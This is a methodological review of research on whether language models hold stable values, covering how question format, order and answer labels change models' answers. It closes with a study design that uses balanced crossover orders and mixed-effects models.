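Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, asked whether a model's answers within one session fit together the way a person's do. They gave the 57-item PVQ to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They describe this as a single session, but their main experiment sent all 57 items in one message, which this report calls single-round asking.

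People's ratings of different values are correlated. For example, those who rate benevolence highly tend to rate universalism highly and power low. Rozen and colleagues calculated these correlations across 300 runs for each prompt, then drew a map that places strongly correlated values close together. For people, the map is roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. The researchers rotated each model's map to match the one for 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between corresponding points. A lower total means a more human-like pattern, and 0 would be a perfect match.

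The five prompts differed in what they told the model about the person answering. These are the totals at a temperature of zero:

| Prompt | What it adds | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Value Anchor | One value the person holds, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
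| Persona | A short description written by the model | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Names | A title and surname | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

With the basic prompt, the models either varied very little between runs or answered differently on items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model can't be treated as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. The published version of the paper adds the example of GPT-4, which ranked obeying rules first and caring for those close to it 18th. People rank obeying rules 16th and caring for those close to them first.

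Of these two failures, only disagreement between items on the same value is evidence against a coherent set of priorities. One person who took the test 300 times should also give much the same answers each time, so a lack of variation between runs doesn't suggest incoherence. It does make the correlations meaningless, because there is almost nothing to correlate. At a temperature of zero, the basic prompt varied only in whether the items described men or women, so 300 runs should produce about two distinct sets of answers.

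The Value Anchor prompt adds the missing variation by assigning the simulated person in each run a value, called the anchor. Rozen and colleagues found that the model rated the anchor highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the values opposite it lowest. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the ratings roughly followed a sine wave around the circle.

That wave is enough to produce the human-like map. Suppose the anchor lies at angle θ on the circle, and the model's rating of a value at angle φ is

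rating = c + A cos(φ − θ),

where c is the average rating and A is the strength of the anchor's effect. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation across runs between values at φ₁ and φ₂ works out as cos(φ₁ − φ₂). With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95, while values on opposite sides correlate at almost −1. Noise would weaken these correlations but keep the circular pattern.

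This calculation doesn't require the answers to influence one another. A model could produce the same map if it saw the anchor and a single item in each of 57 separate conversations and rated each item by its closeness to the anchor. The result shows that the models can work out which values go together for a described person. Without a condition that presents each item separately, it can't show whether seeing the other items or answers made the ratings more coherent. It also provides little evidence of what a model ranks highest when nobody assigns it a value.

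### Accepting or rejecting every possible offer

Experimental economists also have a method for collecting fairness judgements in a single round. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. With the direct-response method, the responder sees one actual offer, such as 30 dollars out of 100, and decides. With the strategy method, the responder states in advance which of all the possible offers they would accept. The researcher then pays both players according to the responder's answer for the offer the proposer actually made.

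Only one of the responder's answers will count, and the responder doesn't know which, so they have a reason to answer each as if it were real. The method also yields data on rare offers. If almost every proposer offers 40 or 50 dollars, direct responses provide little evidence of how people would treat an offer of 10, but with the strategy method every responder answers for that offer too.

This advantage mostly disappears with a language model. A person who has already judged nine offers remembers them, but a researcher can show a model each offer in a new conversation. Asking about all the offers in a single prompt then saves only time and computation, and it may change the answers.

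Here is an invented example. Asked in isolation, a model accepts 20 dollars 30% of the time, 30 dollars 50% of the time and 40 dollars 70% of the time. If the answers are independent, 30% of the sets of three will contain a contradiction, in which the model accepts a smaller offer and rejects a larger one. Now suppose that in a single round the model answers with the same probabilities, except that it never contradicts an earlier answer. Once it accepts an offer it accepts all larger ones, and once it rejects an offer it rejects all smaller ones. The acceptance rates become:

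| Offer | Isolated | Single round, smallest first | Single round, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dollars | 30% | 30% | 10.5% |
| 30 dollars | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| 40 dollars | 70% | 89.5% | 70% |

The contradictions are all gone, and each reply has a clear threshold below which the model rejects every offer. But the threshold depends on which offer comes first in the list, because accepting or rejecting an early offer makes the model more likely to do the same with later ones. A researcher who saw only one of the single-round columns could mistake the consistent replies for a firm standard of fairness.

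### Comparing the formats directly

Rozen and colleagues repeated their value questionnaire on two Llama models, presenting the items one after another. With the Value Anchor prompt, the match to the human map hardly changed. At a temperature of zero, the figure stayed at 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B and went from 0.10 to 0.14 for Llama 3.1 70B. The figures changed more with other prompts. For the 70B model, the Persona figure fell from 0.37 to 0.20, while at a temperature of 0.7 the Names figure rose from 0.44 to 0.69.

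They also compared how closely each format's ranking of the values matched the human ranking. The 2024 preprint reports a significant difference for the 70B model with the basic prompt, but the published version reports no significant differences. Neither result is strong evidence, because a test based on only 19 values has little power. If one format's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.80, the standard test would detect a difference only if the other format's correlation were below about 0.39. Two formats could also match the human ranking equally well but rank particular values differently.

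Kreutner and colleagues compared all three formats, but they had models simulate survey respondents rather than state their own values. In their full results, asking the questions in sequence brought the spread of answers closer to the human data than asking them in isolation for nine of the ten models, and asking them in a single round did so for eight. The single round gave the closest match for five models, sequential asking for four and isolated asking for one. The largest gain was in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose distance from the human spread fell from 27.5 points in isolation to 18.2 in a single round.

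This measure shows how well each format reproduces people's answers, but not how many individual answers changed between formats. A better match may also come from questions in the same prompt influencing each other's answers, which a study of the model's own values needs to exclude. *SCBO* (2026), a method for predicting survey answers, deliberately uses this influence. It puts several questions in one prompt and chooses their grouping and order, because people's answers to related questions are strongly correlated. Agreement between related answers is realistic when the goal is to predict a person's answers, but when the goal is to measure a model's stated values, that agreement could come from the grouping.

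The fairness experiments cover fewer formats. The pirate study used only sessions, and the kidney study compared its sessions with isolated questions. None of these experiments used all three formats to ask a model the same questions about its own values or fairness judgements.

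## Whether changing answers mean that a model has no stable values

A model that accepts a share in one format and rejects it in another may have no settled view of the share. It may instead have a settled view, which one of the formats distorts, or it may be answering a different question in each format. Studies that compare methods can test these explanations because each implies different results.

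### Three readings of a changed answer

On the view that a model has no stable values, the method of asking produces the answer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* points out that the objective of predicting text does not require a model to weigh the values at stake. A model trained on text by many writers can imitate many of them, so a small change to the prompt may lead it to imitate a different one. If this view is right, a model's ranking of values in one format should be a poor guide to its ranking in another.

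On the distortion reading, the model has a stance and each question format adds its own error to the answers. The study of yes-or-no bias supports this, because one graded position plus a shift caused by the printed order could account for Claude Sonnet's answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, estimating preferences together with errors such as a bias towards repetition. If this reading is right, scores may change with the format, but the ranking of values should mostly stay the same, and correcting for known biases should leave a single scale.

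On the different-questions reading, models give different answers, as they should, because they are answering different questions. In the pirate study, the models' main criterion changed with the question, from a standard of fairness to their own payoff. Similarly, a model rating a single value judges how important it is, but a model choosing between two values has to decide which one to give up.

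| Reading | Order of values in another format | After correcting for known biases |
|---|---|---|
| No values | Little relation | No common scale |
| Distortion | Mostly the same | One scale for all formats |
| Different questions | May change, for reasons found in the task | One scale for each task |

A reading can be right about one model or question and wrong about another.

### Ratings, choices and written replies

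*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 5,144 situations in three ways. Each situation had two or five possible responses. The models rated each response separately, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote a reply without seeing any options. They also answered the 40-item PVQ. The study covered 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. *STONIC* left out proprietary frontier models because it also examined the models' internal states, as *GYROval* (2026) notes.

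In all 17 configurations with usable data, the model tended to choose the response it had rated higher, and this held in each of the four collections of situations. The median rate was about 73%, with ties counted as half. Ten of the 17 passed all the study's checks. The other 18 configurations gave too few valid answers, which isn't evidence about their values either way.

Chetvergov and colleagues also used software to label the values in each response, and then compared the resulting orders of values:

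| Methods compared | Median correlation between orders |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and written replies | 0.50 |
| Ratings and written replies | 0.43 |
| PVQ and written replies | 0.04 |

The first figure is hard to reconcile with the view that the model has no stable values, though it may be somewhat inflated because the ratings and choices concern the same responses with the same labels. The 73% rate is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on labels.

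The weaker match with written replies is harder to interpret. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The model's written reply focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. A written reply can raise considerations that none of the listed responses mention, which is consistent with the view that the model answers a different question in each format.

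Labelling errors could also weaken the match. The main labelling software found no value in almost half of the written replies, and human annotators agreed only moderately on a sample of 200. Random errors should mostly average out over thousands of situations, but software that regularly misses a particular value would rank that value too low.

The models showed another kind of continuity. When they later had to choose between their own reply and a listed response, all 17 configurations that met the test's criteria strongly preferred their own, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1. However, they may have recognised a familiar style rather than the values behind it.

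### Questionnaires and everyday replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* also found a poor match between a model's answers to the PVQ and its replies to queries. The study took 104 real queries with five possible replies each, and measured the probability that eight open models assigned to each reply. A reply counted as expressing a value if people who scored higher on that value tended to say the reply was closer to their own thinking. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability of the replies that expressed it.

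The 40-item and 21-item questionnaires gave similar rankings of the values, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. In the replies, power ranked higher and hedonism lower for all eight models, but which other values rose or fell varied by model. No single correction would therefore make the rankings match for every model, which counts against a version of the distortion reading in which all models share the same bias.

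The questionnaires also made the models look more coherent than their replies did. The value that an item measured explained 53% of the variation in PVQ answers, compared with 23% expected by chance. It explained about 4% of the variation in the replies, which is the chance level.

Models may be consistent on the PVQ partly because they recognise what each item measures. To test this, the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. The share of variation explained fell from 53% to 43%, but the drop occurred in only five of the eight models and wasn't statistically significant. On a personality test, the share fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in every model.

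The probability of a fixed reply is also an imperfect measure of values, because it depends on the reply's length, style and vocabulary as well as the values it expresses. The gap remained after adjusting for length, but style is harder to adjust for.

Still, the reply scores were not just noise, because training four models to follow instructions changed their reply scores in similar ways. The average similarity of these changes was 0.78, where 1 means the same direction. But their similarity to the changes in PVQ scores was −0.10, so a change in questionnaire scores was a poor guide to the change in everyday replies.

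### Self-reports and decisions

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared PVQ scores with decisions in 3,000 situations from Reddit posts. The situations were turned into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values. Ten models answered five versions of each prompt. Changing the wording changed PVQ scores by an average of 9.3% of their mean, but it changed the share of decisions that favoured each value by only 2.5%.

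Huang and colleagues conclude that value-guided decisions are highly stable across prompts, but their comparison of these decisions with PVQ answers is uneven. The models answered the PVQ in a single round but each decision question in isolation. A PVQ score also rests on only a few items, while a decision score combines thousands of choices, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The 2.5% figure therefore shows that overall priorities were steady, but many individual decisions could still have changed.

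The correlation between PVQ scores and decisions was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 human participants. Few people would conclude from the human figure that people have no values. Rating how similar one is to someone who wants to be rich is a different task from advising a parent in a dispute, so a weak correlation is compatible with the view that the answers differ because the questions do.

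That reading can't explain every disagreement. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), researchers asked models for the highest annual tax they would pay in nine scenarios. A Claude Haiku model's median answers ranged from 575 to 1,650 dollars. But when asked to vote yes or no in a referendum, the same model voted for a 3,000-dollar tax every time, even though the prompt gave it a lower income. Both questions concern the same limit, so at least one set of answers must be wrong.

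On the distortion reading, a strong bias towards "yes" in the referendum could explain the contradiction. But the answers to the open question aren't a reliable standard for correcting it, because letting the model reason before it named a figure made them 2.8 times as high.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when six models estimated what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If the person would pay 50 dollars more for one flight than for another, then a payment of 50 dollars should also make them indifferent to swapping the two. The models' answers often broke this rule by large amounts, so no single scale could reproduce them. However, these were judgements about someone else's preferences, not the models' own.

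### Preference cycles

The strictest tests keep the format the same and look for contradictions between choices. One such contradiction is a preference cycle. Suppose a model judges breaking a promise worse than cheating, cheating worse than insulting an elder, and insulting an elder worse than breaking a promise. No ranking of these acts by how wrong they are can produce those choices, because breaking a promise would have to be worse than itself. Choices without such cycles are called transitive.

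*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five models on violations of seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care. Each set of 21 choices compared every principle with every other. Each model completed a set at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, making 60 sets in total. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, with reasoning turned off.

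In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices in each pair fitted a single ranking. Random choices would do this only 0.24% of the time, because only 7! (5,040) of the 2²¹ possible patterns of choices are rankings. But only eight sets still fitted when every choice had to have a probability of at least 90%.

Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok's ranking was almost completely reversed. A preference for one position can even create a ranking, because a model that always picks the first option will appear to rank the principles perfectly if the pairs always list them in the same sequence. A transitive set of choices is therefore weaker evidence of a moral ranking if the ranking disappears when the order is reversed.

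Averaging the sets hid these problems. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, with violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. For at least three of them, this ranking matched none of the individual sets. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Judgement | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
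| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Each set contains a cycle, but the averages put A above B and B above C.

The researchers call the average ranking an artefact. Someone who sees the changing answers as distortions of stable values could reply that averaging over both presentation orders is the right way to remove position bias. The published averages can't settle this, because they combine the severity levels as well as the orders. People had also rated the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty at every level, so the average ranking may reflect how severe the violations were rather than which principle the model favours.

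A model might also switch between several rankings, a possibility that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explores. In the transitivity test, however, only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings.

Some cycles may arise because the format forces a choice where the model has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" when stating their preferences, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. "Depends" can be a considered answer, so these figures don't measure indifference alone.

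### Value ladders

Mazeika and colleagues claimed that models' forced choices reveal coherent values, and that larger models are more coherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making one option better or worse in small steps. For example, "A human is happy for ten minutes" became the middle of seven steps, ranging from a flicker of contentment to the greatest happiness of the person's life.

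If a model prefers this outcome to some fixed alternative, it should also prefer a better version of it. Ajayi and colleagues compared each step of 100 ladders with 30 alternatives, 20 times per pair. Write p₁ to p₇ for how often the model chose each step over the same alternative. Their main test was whether

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇,

so that the rate never falls as the outcome improves.

When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When they compared the steps with fixed alternatives, only 59.5% of the sequences passed the test. MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a web presentation of the study, gives an example in which GLM-4.5 chose between human happiness and saving an alligator's life. At two points on the ladder, the model became less likely to choose human happiness when the amount of happiness increased.

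A failed sequence isn't always a preference cycle. If the rate falls from 90% to 80%, the model still prefers both steps to the alternative. A cycle requires the rate to cross 50%, so that the model prefers the worse step to the alternative and the alternative to the better step. The 40.5% of sequences that failed includes some dips that aren't cycles. The overall trend was strong, with a line that never falls explaining 93% of the variation on average.

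The test can also be too lenient. A model that chooses the alternative at every step produces a flat line and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80% with reasoning, but its average line was notably flat, so its score may partly reflect insensitivity to the steps.

Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 41%, below the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini at 54%. Turning on reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models tested both ways, including GPT-5.4, which reached 59%. The sixth, GLM-4.5, fell from 80% to 71%.

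The claim that models have no stable values is therefore too strong in general. Models distinguish better outcomes from worse ones, and their ratings help predict their choices. But their preferences are often too coarse, or too dependent on the order of the options, to support a precise ranking, and they may have no stable preference on some close questions.

### Stable answers and actual behaviour

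A model's answers are stable if they stay the same in different formats, and valid if they measure what the researcher wants to know, such as how the model will behave. A model could give the answer "Very much like me" about helping others in every format and still give unhelpful advice.

Low stability does limit validity, because random error weakens any correlation. As a rough guide, the highest correlation that two measures can show is

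√(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities, meaning how closely each would agree with a repeat of itself. If we use the 0.74 agreement between the two PVQ versions as the questionnaire's reliability and suppose that the reply scores have a reliability of only 0.5, the limit is about 0.61. The observed correlation was about 0.3, so random error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The PVQ can measure something stable that isn't a good guide to everyday replies.

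*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in research on personality. It compared the models' self-descriptions with human ratings of the models' responses to other prompts.

Some value rankings do predict later behaviour. In experiments that Tim published on the forum LessWrong, the rankings came from single-turn answers to 43,960 questions, each of which set two values against each other. The ranking used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every value a strength θ and estimates the probability that value i wins over value j as

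p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

On questions left out of the fitting, the rankings predicted the winner 62% of the time for o4-mini and 88% of the time for Grok-4, compared with 50% by chance.

Tim then chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-4.1-mini for longer conversations. An AI auditor held conversations with each model, covering 20 pairs of values, and an automated grader scored how strongly the model expressed each value. For each model, the ranking predicted more often than chance which value in a pair the model expressed more strongly. It was less accurate for GPT-4.1-mini, whose values were closer together in θ. The difference in θ between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" was 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok-4, which correspond to probabilities of about 85% and 99.9% that the model prefers dramatic craft.

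This suggests that strong preferences can carry over from single questions to conversations. But Tim selected models with predictable rankings and pairs with large differences, so the result doesn't show that weaker preferences carry over too. Comparisons between models succeeded for only some pairs of models. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values also mostly failed to reduce refusals. A ranking that predicts what a model emphasises in conversation may therefore not predict whether it will comply with a request.

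### When an answer should change

A model would be at fault if it gave the same answer regardless of morally relevant facts. A change is justified when the new version of a question gives a good reason for a different verdict, but not when only something irrelevant has changed, such as the letter beside an option.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied changes in answers that might be warranted. They started with 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or made the victims members of the decision-maker's family. They asked every question in isolation and averaged the results over three question forms and both orders of the options.

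Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models with a strong initial preference for following rules shifted about as much as the others. People shifted too, by 8 points for explicit benefits, 11 for vivid suffering and 12 for family ties. On average, the models shifted most in response to explicit benefits, which moved people least.

Agreeing with people on the original dilemmas didn't guarantee that a model would change its answers for the same reasons. GPT-4o mini matched the human verdict on 65% of the dilemmas in the survey, but the correlation between its shifts and people's was only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of change.

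These shifts show that a model can respond to context without being arbitrary, but they don't show that each change was justified. Sauter and Schirmer didn't test the effect of adding irrelevant details, so some of the shift could come simply from changing the text. People can also dispute whether the changes are morally relevant. A vivid description of suffering may draw attention to a fact the model had underweighted, or it may sway the verdict without adding a reason. Many people think family ties justify special treatment, while others think a fair judge should ignore them. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model ought to be.

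Earlier questions can also provide a relevant comparison. A model that has held a kidney patient responsible in one case may reconsider after seeing a second case in which the patient had no way of knowing the risk. If the comparison justifies the new verdict, the model should give the same two verdicts after considering both cases, whichever came first.

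## How to design a study that controls for format and order

To test whether the order of two cases changes a model's verdicts, a researcher has to present them in both orders. Ten cases have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a study can use only a few and has to choose them carefully. The protocol below gives one model ten fairness vignettes. Each describes a division of goods and ends with "Is your share acceptable?", which the model answers with yes or no.

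### Choosing ten orders

Suppose vignette 7 always comes straight after vignette 6. If the model accepts it unusually often, we can't tell from the data whether the cause is the share itself or the vignette before it. Medical researchers face the same problem in crossover trials, where each patient takes several treatments in turn. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* (Jiang and Chinchilli, 2026) defines first-order carryover as the lingering effect of the treatment immediately before the current one. A design is balanced for this effect if each treatment comes immediately before every other treatment equally often.

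Ten vignettes can be balanced with only ten orders, so that each vignette takes each position once and directly follows each of the other nine once. Written one per row, these orders form a Williams square. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed that this kind of balance takes *n* orders when the number of treatments *n* is even and 2*n* when it is odd, so nine vignettes would need 18.

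A common method numbers the vignettes 0 to 9 and starts with the order 0, 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5. Adding 1 to every number, with 9 becoming 0, gives the next order, and repeating this gives a square of ten orders. The square balances only direct neighbours. Vignette 3 comes two places after vignette 2 in four of the ten orders, but never two places after vignette 7. This imbalance matters because an earlier question stays in the context until the conversation ends, unlike a drug that leaves the body before the next treatment.

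A stricter kind of square solves this. In it, no vignette follows another at the same distance more than once, whether the distance is one place or nine. Ollis (2021), in *Roman and Vatican crossover designs*, notes that such a square exists whenever *n* + 1 is a prime number, and 11 is prime. With the vignettes numbered 1 to 10, order *r* lists the multiples of *r*, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

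| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
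| 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The researcher should number the vignettes at random, because numbering them by the size of the share would make order 1 run from the smallest share to the largest.

### Running the three formats

In the sequential format, the researcher runs three sessions with each of the ten orders, for a total of 30 sessions and 300 calls to the model. The single-round format also uses each order three times, but takes only 30 calls because each call returns ten answers. In the isolated format, the researcher sends each vignette to the model alone 30 times, which takes another 300 calls. These 630 calls produce 30 answers per vignette in each format.

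Running all 630 calls a second time, with the same prompts and orders, shows how much the answers vary by chance. If the model accepts a vignette half the time, the acceptance rates in two sets of 30 independent answers will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. A difference of that size between formats is therefore weak evidence of a format effect.

A third run offers "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) shows why question order and answer labels need to be tested together. Kang gave a small open model pairs of survey questions in both orders, then repeated the test with the answer letters A and B swapped. The order effect was the sum of the changes in the two questions' answer rates, so it could be at most 2. For one pair, it was 1.456 with one assignment of letters and 0.026 with the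 other. A study that used only one assignment could have reported either a large order effect or almost none.

The temperature should be above zero and the same in every format, so that repeated draws can give different answers. Many answers still won't vary. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of the combinations of question and model produced the same answer in all 33 draws, even though 12 of those draws reversed the options. In Kang's main test, 17 of 18 question pairs had one answer with a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured.

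If the model gives a firm verdict on all ten vignettes, the study can detect only effects strong enough to overturn a firm verdict. Piloting a larger pool of vignettes helps the researcher find some on which the model is divided. The main study should then collect new answers, because a vignette that splits five to five in a short pilot may have done so by chance, and reusing those answers would make the model look less decided than it is.

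### Separating the causes

To tell consistency, contrast, salience and repetition apart, the researcher changes what the history contains. Nine of the ten calls in each session have some history, which makes 270 calls in all. For each of them, the researcher makes four more calls with the same vignette in the same position:

| History before the vignette | What could affect the answer |
|---|---|
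| Unrelated text of equal length | The extra text |
| The earlier vignettes, with "Noted" in place of each answer | The extra text, contrast and salience |
| The earlier vignettes, with "yes" after each | All of these, plus consistency with "yes" and repetition of it |
| The earlier vignettes, with "no" after each | All of these, plus consistency with "no" and repetition of it |

Putting "Noted" after each earlier vignette keeps the alternation between question and reply. The unrelated text should follow the same pattern. These four conditions add 1,080 calls, which brings the total to 2,970 per model.

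Here are invented results for one vignette:

| Condition | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Isolated | 40% |
| After unrelated text | 42% |
| After the earlier vignettes without answers | 30% |
| After the earlier vignettes with the model's own answers | 45% |
| After the earlier vignettes with "yes" after each | 55% |
| After the earlier vignettes with "no" after each | 25% |

The earlier vignettes lowered acceptance by 12 points compared with unrelated text, and the model's own answers then raised it by 15. Because these effects mostly cancel, acceptance differs by only 5 points between isolated and sequential asking, which could easily be noise. The 30-point gap between the last two rows also shows that the earlier answers matter.

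To separate consistency from repetition, the researcher can fill the history with unrelated questions whose answer is "yes", such as whether 17 is a prime number. If acceptance still rises, the likely cause is repetition, because the history contains no similar case for the model to be consistent with.

In a related experiment with 12 models, *AMEL* (2026) compares histories full of "yes", "no" or neutral answers. For ambiguous items, the "yes" history raised the study's bias score by 0.200 relative to the neutral one, while the "no" history lowered it by only 0.046. For clearly negative items, the effect of the "yes" history was close to zero (0.004). Because "yes" and "no" histories can have effects of very different sizes, a study needs both, plus a neutral history for comparison.

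Fixed answers have a drawback, since the history may contain a "yes" that the model would never have given, for example to a share worth almost nothing. Kang avoids this problem with pairs of questions. After question A, Kang's procedure puts each possible answer into the history in turn and measures the answer to question B each time. It then weights the results by how likely the model was to give each answer to A:

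p(B yes) = p(A yes) × p(B yes | A yes) + p(A no) × p(B yes | A no)

An unlikely answer to A therefore has little effect on the result. The tenth vignette, however, follows nine earlier answers, which can combine in 2⁹ (512) ways, so this method is practical only for short sequences.

### A model for the results

A mixed-effects model can estimate the effects of format and position together while allowing for differences between sessions. For yes-or-no answers, one suitable form is

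log(p / (1 − p)) = α_v + φ_f + δ_fv + π_f k + u_s,

where p is the probability of a "yes" and the other terms are:

- α_v, the starting level for vignette v in the isolated format
- φ_f, the average shift in format f compared with isolated asking
- δ_fv, the interaction of format with vignette, meaning how far vignette v departs from that average shift
- π_f, the change per position in format f, where the position k runs from −4.5 to 4.5 and is 0 for isolated questions
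- u_s, how lenient session s is compared with the average session

The first four terms are fixed effects, so the model estimates a separate value for each vignette, format or combination. Session is a random effect, so the model treats the sessions as a sample and estimates how much they vary. This term applies only to sequential and single-round asking, because an isolated call produces only one answer.

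Opposite shifts cancel out in φ_f but still show up in the interaction, δ_fv. If the first answers in the 30 sequential sessions differ from the isolated answers by more than noise, something besides the history differs between the set-ups, such as the general instructions.

The left side of the equation is in log-odds, so the same shift changes the probability of acceptance less when the verdict is firm, as it did with the yes-or-no dilemmas. If the model accepts a vignette all 30 times in one format, the ordinary method gives no finite estimate for that combination. The researcher can then either use a version that penalises extreme values or compare the acceptance rates directly.

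Ratings need a different model, such as the cumulative link mixed models that *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used for ratings of moral dilemmas. These models treat the answers as ordered categories and don't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

Researchers also have to decide whether to treat the vignettes as fixed or random effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompt variants as random so that its conclusions apply to all the items and prompts a study might have used. It treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. With only ten vignettes, fixed effects are the safer choice, but the conclusions then apply only to those ten.

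### Why 30 sessions are not 30 participants

Counting 30 sessions with one model as 30 participants exaggerates the sample size and makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The sessions all start from the same parameters, whereas 30 people would bring different experiences to a question about fairness. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers from fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's possible outputs, but they aren't independent in the way that answers from different people are.

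If a model accepts a vignette in 24 of 30 isolated calls, the 95% interval for its acceptance rate runs from about 61% to 92%. With 2,400 of 3,000 calls, the interval narrows to between 79% and 81%. Both intervals describe only this model with this prompt. Support for a claim about language models in general depends on how many different models the study tested.

Treating repeated answers as independent observations is an even worse mistake at a temperature of zero. Thirty identical "yes" answers seem to show an acceptance rate of at least 88%, but they may be one observation copied 30 times.

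Answers within a sequential session may also depend on one another. If their intraclass correlation is 0.3, the 300 sequential answers estimate the overall acceptance rate only as precisely as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81, independent answers would. The problem is smaller for a single vignette, because its 30 answers come from 30 separate sessions.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that standard formulas give sample sizes that are far too small for models, because models' responses vary so little. It advises planning the sample around independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, and naming one or a few main comparisons in advance.

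### Which format to rely on

When a study compares a model with people, it makes sense to give both the same format. The pirate study did this by giving the model the same ten-question sessions as its participants. Both then read the same material, but carryover from earlier questions remains and may affect people and models differently.

Suppose people accept a certain share 60% of the time when they see it alone and 65% of the time in a session, while the model accepts it 60% of the time alone and 80% in a session. People and the model then differ by 15 points in sessions, but they don't differ when the share is seen alone. If the human data come only from sessions, the researcher can't calculate the gap for shares seen alone, but can still run the model in both formats and report whether its rate changes, as the kidney study did.

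If everyone in the human study saw the items in the same order, the main comparison should use that order for the model too. The model should also be tested on the ten balanced orders to show how much order matters. A new human study can also balance its orders. For example, *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* used a Williams design to order the 372 sentences that each participant rated.

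Asking each question in isolation removes carryover, but it resembles only some kinds of real use. It closely matches a program that sends a model one application at a time, but not someone who discusses a family inheritance with a model for an hour before asking whether the division is fair. A sequence of ten unrelated vignettes doesn't resemble that conversation much either, so a study of such use should put the question at the end of realistic conversations about inheritance.

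No format is neutral, even for routine scoring. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that asking models about several criteria together instead of separately significantly changed their scores on many of them, though most of the changes were small to moderate.

### Averaging over variants

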